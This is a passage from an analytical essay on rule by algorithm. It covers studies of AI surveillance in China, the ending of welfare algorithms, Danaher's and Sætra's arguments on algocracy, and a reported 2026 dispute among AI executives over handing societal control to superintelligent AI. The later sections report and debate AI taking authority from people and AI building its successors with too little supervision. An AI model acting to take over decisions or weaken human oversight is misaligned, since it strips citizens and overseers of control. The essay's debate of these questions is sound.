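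Singapore has no official poverty line, so official figures don't show how many people are poor or whether the number is rising. Its published measure of inequality, which leaves out income from assets and much of the non-citizen population, fell over a decade. The bank UBS estimated that wealth inequality had risen. Both can be true, because income and wealth can move in different directions, but the choice of measure favours the government's account.

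Critics have responded by collecting their own data. Activists compiled a map of 455 recorded deaths of migrant workers between 2000 and 2022, and academics organised a count of homeless people and a study of the minimum income a household needs. This data helps them argue their case in a political culture that respects numbers, but relying on it also means accepting that an argument without numbers is taken less seriously.

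Teo is active in the circles the study describes. Seven of the 28 people contacted declined to take part, and the sample does not represent Singaporeans in general. The interviews are good evidence of how critics experience the system but much weaker evidence of how officials make choices. Missing data may reflect caution or poor record-keeping as well as policy. Singapore also has press controls and laws against "fake news", and the study cannot separate their effects from those of selective statistics.

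### Whether the technology prevents unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) linked reports of local unrest in China to government contracts. It found that police bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. The study covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

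Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make effective cameras look as if they caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police cannot control. Suppose good protest weather brings ten extra protests to a district with little facial recognition and six to a similar district with a lot of it. The difference of four would suggest that the technology prevented some protests. The researchers found that such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more AI for public security than in places that had bought less. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, which counts against the explanation that these places were just richer or better run.

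Police forces that bought more of the technology also hired fewer new staff afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is the best evidence that such systems make control cheaper, in contrast to the exhausting home visits in Xinjiang. The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after their first contract with a police agency in an area with recent unrest, firms were producing about 49% more software, including commercial programs, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting.

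Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their measure of unrest is also open to doubt because it comes from news reports. If places with more facial recognition also suppress news of protests more thoroughly, recorded unrest would vary less with the weather there even if the protests went ahead. The hiring result does not depend on those reports in the same way.

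A government can also benefit from surveillance without breaking up any protests, if people censor themselves. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people weigh their wish to speak against the risk of punishment. Suppose punishment would lower someone's well-being by 50 units and speaking out would raise it by 20. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected loss is 5 units and she speaks. If better surveillance raises that chance to 60%, the expected loss is 30 units and she keeps quiet, so her self-censorship does not appear in arrest records. The paper also cites an immediate fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics in June 2013, after the press revealed the US National Security Agency's online surveillance. The punishments had not changed, so knowing about the surveillance seems to have been enough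 to deter people, in a democracy too. The model also predicts that Russia's newer censorship equipment will produce more self-censorship than China's, but this is not a measured result.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. Weber (2025), in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a study for the US-funded National Endowment for Democracy, cites research that China sells AI surveillance disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, which are more likely to buy it during domestic unrest. This suggests that governments hope the technology will help them keep control, but doesn't show whether it does. Some analysts think China's control rests mainly on police and informers, whom a buyer cannot import. Weber replies that many autocracies already have plenty of both. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, whereas China a decade ago had about one uniformed officer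 for every 700. The comparison is rough because it leaves out China's informers and party workers, but it is consistent with technology accounting for some of China's control. Weber also writes that leaders and security services still make most public security decisions themselves.

### What courts, reporters and voters stopped

Democracies have shut down several harmful systems, but mostly in welfare. A Dutch court ended SyRI, an Amsterdam alderman stopped Smart Check, and the Australian government gave up Robodebt's income averaging when a case reached the Federal Court. Elections played a smaller part. Australia's change of government in 2022 led to a Royal Commission, but the averaging had ended more than two years earlier.

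Policing systems have been much harder to stop. Sania and colleagues found that both Flock's network and the British vans were still expanding. Outside researchers had studied the vans and criticised how much discretion officers had, but Britain relied on a patchwork of recommendations, which gave courts little to enforce. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, partly because of international pressure, though nobody has confirmed this. Palestinians in Gaza could not have voted it out because they cannot vote in Israeli elections.

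Part of the reason is that a person who loses a benefit usually gets a letter and can challenge the decision, while a driver recorded by a number-plate camera on the way to a protest gets no notice and may never learn that an officer searched for the plate. Flock's cameras also operate in more than 6,000 American cities under many different owners. A city council can end its contract, but its residents will still pass cameras in the next town. Divided ownership also makes it harder for one ruler to control the whole network, although informal sharing weakens that protection. Voters may also want the cameras, which their sponsors justify as a way to catch criminals.

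Leaks, exiles and foreign organisations exposed the Xinjiang platform in China, but the exposure did not stop it. Human Rights Watch notes that the police ministry answers only to the party. A few people have sued Chinese police for collecting biometric data, with unclear results. Outside pressure has worked mainly on suppliers. In February 2019 the American company Thermo Fisher Scientific announced it would stop selling DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police. By then, the police had been taking samples from residents aged 12 to 65 for more than a year.

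## Whether better decisions would justify rule by algorithm

Robodebt is easy to condemn because its calculations were wrong, and the Xinjiang platform because its operators used it for repression. It is harder to judge a program that a democracy uses for decent purposes and that decides more accurately than officials do. The trials of risk scores do not show that such programs exist for most public decisions. If one does, a voter could still object that nobody understands how it decides. A supporter could reply that people who need help with their rent care more about getting the right answer than about understanding the method.

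### From rule by the knowledgeable to rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher develops the voter's objection. He uses "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, as a neutral term. He focuses on opacity, the risk that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a result, and sets aside the worry that governments collect data secretly.

Danaher's argument is about legitimacy, the property a coercive procedure needs to have rightful authority over people. One view is that a procedure earns legitimacy through its results, and another is that it does so through how it treats people, for example by giving them a hearing. Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. But a court judged only on its procedure could justify a disastrous ruling by saying it had listened to everyone.

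Danaher models his argument on one that the political philosopher David Estlund examined, about whether the people who know most should rule:

1. There are standards, independent of the procedure, by which to judge the results of public decisions.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
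4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds authority.

Estlund calls such rule "epistocracy" and rejects it. He thinks authority needs reasons that the people subject to it can understand and accept, and an elite may judge well without being able to give them. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, mentions two more objections that Estlund discusses: extra votes for graduates would give more power to the social groups that most graduates come from, and those groups may have biases of their own.

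A program does not belong to a social class, but the demand for understandable reasons applies to it directly, and Danaher builds his own argument on that demand:

5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
7. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate procedures.

Good results make the threat worse, because they give people a reason to keep extending the systems. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, so very different products end up side by side. The system wastes less and moves stock faster, but workers cannot find anything without its directions. He fears that public administration could reach the same state through a series of changes that each looked like an improvement.

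Danaher thinks the state has to respect people as moral equals when it coerces them. People therefore need to know more than that a tax program picks out likely evaders. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though Danaher does not demand that every citizen read the code.

Premise 6 is easier to dispute than premise 5, because designers could try to build systems that people understand. Danaher gives three reasons this is difficult. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret, learned models often produce results without an explanation, and new programs run on top of older ones until hardly anyone understands the whole. But secrecy is partly a legal choice, as the European rulings on credit scores show, and many offices that work on paper are also too complicated for an outsider to follow.

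Some of the harm from opacity comes through worse results. Suppose officials wrongly refuse benefits to 10,000 people a year but give reasons, and half of those people win on appeal, leaving 5,000 without money they are entitled to. A computer program that wrongly refuses only 6,000, but gives no reasons that anyone can contest, leaves all 6,000 without it. The program is more accurate but produces worse results. If it wrongly refused only 2,000, it would produce better results even if no appeals succeeded, and anyone who still objected would have to say that being able to understand and contest a decision matters for its own sake. Danaher believes that it does, but he also gives weight to results, so his argument shows that opacity does harm, not that a government must never accept it. He gives no rule for weighing accuracy against understanding.

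### Why Danaher doubts both resistance and accommodation

Morozov wants citizens to treat such systems as a political problem and even to sabotage them. Danaher doubts that this resistance would work, because the technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. He also doubts that it would be right, because an understaffed tax agency can use algorithms to find evasion its officials would miss, and the recovered tax pays for public services.

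Resistance might also make some decisions less fair. Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He suggests that members of a privileged majority may dislike automated profiling because they can no longer count on officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build the same biases into software, but he thinks designers who look for bias may be able to reduce it. Dutch experience with welfare profiling suggests that designers often don't check for bias.

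Accommodation would mean keeping the systems and finding some other way for people to take part. The obvious way is human review, but reviewers can't do this properly unless they understand the model. If only experts understand it, claimants and judges have to take their word for what it does, and the result is the rule by the knowledgeable that Estlund rejected. Danaher concedes that citizens already defer to experts on many matters, but he regards this as a compromise to overcome if possible.

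Other proposals would strengthen citizens directly. Drugs or implants might one day raise people's memory and reasoning to the level of today's experts, but even those experts cannot follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data. People could also film and record the authorities, a practice called "sousveillance", or watching from below. With a recording, the cleaner could prove what an official had told her, but she still would not know why her score was 82.

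Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI system to help them understand the systems that affect them. He thought this possible in the near future, and a claimant can now ask a chatbot what a refusal letter means and which documents to send. This is useful, but the government still holds the data, and a company still designs the assistant. Danaher also worries that people would simply do what their assistants recommended. He notes that teams of people and computers played the best chess at the time, but that top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, which supports his worry. He thinks merging human minds with computers is too speculative to rely on and might not preserve the individual citizen whose participation it was meant to protect.

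Danaher tentatively proposes combining legal limits on opaque systems with some enhancement of ordinary people's abilities, but he is not confident that it would work. The legal limits are much more practical than the enhancement. A benefit office could refuse to buy any model whose results an expert could not explain in court. This might reduce accuracy, but perhaps not by much, since the Colorado child-protection score already uses a fairly simple formula. Claimants would still depend on experts, as they do when they challenge a medical assessment.

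### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

Sætra asks readers to imagine that a society discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that its policies achieve those goals much better than human experts' policies do, and have so far revealed no major errors. Nobody can work out how the box reasons. Sætra's case for using it has three premises:

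- The first purpose of politics is to discover a society's fundamental moral values, and people should judge policies by those values.
- Society should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
- AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, society and the economy.

It follows, at least provisionally, that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. In Sætra's version of technocracy, citizens or their representatives still choose society's goals. He calls the defence "shallow" because it addresses only some of the objections it would need to answer. He also assumes the third premise instead of proving it. In 2020 he did not think AI was ready for such a role, and his main example was a simulation in which an "AI Economist" devised taxes that raised productivity and reduced inequality. AI is far more capable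 now, but a simulation still leaves out much of what makes tax policy difficult.

Sætra answers five objections, though each answer leaves a difficulty.

| Objection | Sætra's answer | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People need political activity to be satisfied | Most people take little part in policy-making now, and some would prefer wealth and leisure | People who do want to shape policy would lose the chance |
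| Government without participation is not legitimate | Everyone could join a debate about fundamental values, which is easier to follow than technical policy | Many disputes are about how to balance values that everybody shares |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | This rule would also forbid automatic braking in cars | A driver can choose another car, but a claimant cannot choose another government |
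| Nobody can follow the machine's reasoning | People can judge it by results, as politicians judge the work of economists | Some results take decades, and a person who loses help needs to know why |
| Nobody is accountable | The law could hold the makers responsible, or a human council could control the machine | The council may not understand the machine well enough to control it |

Sætra and Danaher disagree most directly about transparency. Danaher thinks the opacity of present governments does not excuse equal or greater opacity from algorithms. Sætra replies that an AI technocracy does not have to be ideal, only better than what exists. That is a fair standard, but it does not show that an AI technocracy would be more transparent. Today, a minister who doubts an economist's advice can question the economist and hire another. Sætra also claims that a decision is transparent by definition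 if nothing about it is hidden, even if people have trouble understanding it. A benefit office could meet this definition by publishing its model's several hundred weights, but most claimants would still be unable to object.

His technocracy would require people to keep control of society's values and direction, supervise the system, and have a backup in case it fails or they want to use it less. He notes that many models trained on normal behaviour had problems during the Covid-19 pandemic. He leaves bias, discrimination, privacy and liberty largely to other work, and does not claim to know whether optimisation can solve "wicked" political problems.

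A more serious gap in the argument concerns the power of those who make the system. Nobody made the magical box, so nobody gains power when it rules, whereas real AI systems are made by companies, usually for profit. Sætra accepts that this calls for much stronger supervision. His defence is therefore most persuasive for a hypothetical machine. It is still a useful challenge to Danaher's side, because anyone who would refuse to use even the box has to explain why people should accept worse hospitals or schools in order to govern themselves.

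### Which parts of a health budget an algorithm could settle

Sætra's scheme depends on separating the choice of goals from the choice of policies. König and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Between technochauvinism and human‑centrism*, make a similar separation but warn that algorithms have no place in choosing goals. A program learns from a "ground truth" of known outcomes, but no ground truth exists for whether abortion should be legal, because people disagree about what a good decision would be. They argue that democracy lets people work out what their goals should be and change their minds later, rather than optimising a fixed goal.

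Algorithms can help, in their view, where objectives are fairly clear and stable and similar decisions come up often. These conditions are more likely to hold when choosing policy instruments than in high politics. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has piloted a system that searches reports of bad reactions to medicines already on sale, and some Danish municipalities use algorithms to predict where elderly people will need assistance.

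A fixed health budget shows how far this separation works. Suppose a health service has €12 million for new programmes and three proposals that each cost €6 million and cannot be split.

| Proposal | People helped | Healthy years gained | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hip replacements | 600 | 1,200 | €5,000 |
| A heart clinic in a poor district | 300 | 600 | €10,000 |
| A drug for children with a fatal disease | 20 | 300 | €20,000 |

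An algorithm could help find the facts. It could learn from thousands of past hip operations and might predict the benefits of future ones better than a committee of doctors. It would have much less data on a drug for 20 children, so its estimate of 300 years might be badly wrong. Even the column of healthy years includes a value judgement, since somebody had to decide how much a year of severe pain counts compared with a year without pain.

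An algorithm could also choose many of the means. Once the service has decided to pay for more hip operations, a program could schedule them to keep waiting times short, and managers would soon see whether it worked. But König and Wenzelburger point out that choosing the means can become political again. A program might shorten the average wait by moving all operations to one large hospital, which patients without cars would struggle to reach.

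Which two proposals get the money depends on the service's aim. If the aim is to gain as many healthy years as possible, the service should pay for the hip operations and the clinic, which together gain 1,800 years, and not for the children's drug. If a year of a dying child's life counts more than twice as much as another patient's year, the drug should replace the clinic. A program can calculate that threshold, but it cannot learn from past cases whether the right weight is one or three.

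The service could ask the public, but somebody would have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose 60% of people think a year of a child's life should count the same as a year of anyone else's, and 40% think it should count five times as much. The service would buy the drug if it used the average weight, which is 2.6, but it would pay for the clinic if it followed the majority.

People may also change their goals when they see the consequences. Voters who liked "the most healthy years for the money" might reject it on learning about the 20 children, or might accept it on learning how many heart patients would otherwise lose out. A government that fixed the goal first and left the rest to a machine would give them no chance to reconsider. It would do better to have the program set out the options and their likely effects, and let an elected body choose between them. Most of the calculation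 could still be automatic, but the program would not decide whose years count most. Sætra could accept this arrangement if voters or their representatives could regularly revise the goals.

Some proposals would have AI work out what society's goals should be, as well as how to reach them. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent system, based on what he called "coherent extrapolated volition", that would work out what everybody would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then steer humanity towards it. Hughes compares it to a Communist party that claims to know the workers' true interests better than they do. The comparison is harsh, but the problem is real, because anyone who objected to the result could be told that a wiser version of themselves would agree with it.

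### What citizens say they would accept

The survey evidence is thin. König and Wenzelburger cite a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, in which about 30% of people in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands "could see their politicians replaced by smart machines". They are not sure whether this reflects trust in machines or dissatisfaction with politicians, and their summary doesn't make clear whether those people would welcome the change or merely thought it possible. Replacing politicians is also much more drastic than letting a program schedule hip operations. Opinions may have changed a great deal since 2019, now that many people have used AI themselves.

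Small differences in the arrangement can also affect people's willingness to use an algorithm. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose the model more often if they could adjust its answers. A more useful survey would therefore describe a particular decision, including the error rates of the program and the officials and whether people could appeal. Even a large majority in favour would not fully answer Danaher's objection, because the majority could accept a system whose mistakes fell mainly on a minority who could not understand or challenge them.

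### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public over a version of Estlund's problem. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, AI far more capable than any person. The reasoning is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer.

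This is close to the third step of the argument for epistocracy, with an AI system in place of the knowledgeable elite. The comparison with cars supports only part of this argument. A safer car still takes its passengers where they want to go, whereas a government also chooses goals and can force people to comply. But the argument is strong where nearly everyone shares the goal, as with preventing deaths in accidents. It would be hard to justify letting people die only so that a person could make the decision.

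Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so readers cannot tell from her report how many employees hold this view. She also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

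Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports in Newsweek that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task. Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, where greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him as calling the handover of governance "a terrible idea". He described his view as mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said that more automation could save many lives, but that some uses may need to slow down or stop, including letting AI build its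 successors without enough human supervision.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. The two may be consistent, since handing over life-critical cases could mean letting AI complete tasks under rules that people have made. In government, however, it is hard to separate completing tasks from governing. Scheduling hip operations is a task, and deciding how much a year of a child's life counts is governing, but dividing the health budget involves both.

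Other executives had already called for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and at a New York Times event he too called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In September he had warned the United Nations Security Council that autonomous systems could make decisions that people no longer understand or control, which is nearly the same concern as Danaher's.

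The three men, then, say much the same about the principle. Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products or facing the difficult questions behind them. All of these companies sell systems that take over increasingly complex work, so it would be more informative to know which public decisions each would refuse to automate. Garrison Lovely objects to the whole industry, arguing in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that companies cannot claim to respect democracy while they build machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that. Lovely adds that nobody would vote for it, which is a prediction rather than a survey result.

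Some people expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" in the industry. In a Harvard lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed AI developer who saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligent AI but said it was "not my preferred outcome". Expecting such rule is no reason to think it would be legitimate. The expectation may also help bring it about, if people who could prevent it decide that there is no point in trying. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi dispute the prediction in the Knight First Amendment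 Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they deny that even human-level AI promises a bureaucracy without people.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four parts:

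- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning is a strong practical argument against giving such systems authority now, whatever one thinks of Sætra's box, which the society in his story had tested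 thoroughly and could rely on.

The first part of the compact would still allow a benefit office to let a program refuse claims by itself, as long as officials could see when it went wrong and stop it. Burnham's principle also leaves open which humans should have control, since a dictator who controlled the machines would satisfy it too. He partly answers this by saying that elected governments must shape AI's future, but he does not say which decisions they should refuse to delegate. A health minister could therefore support the compact and still let a program set the weight given to a year of a child's life.
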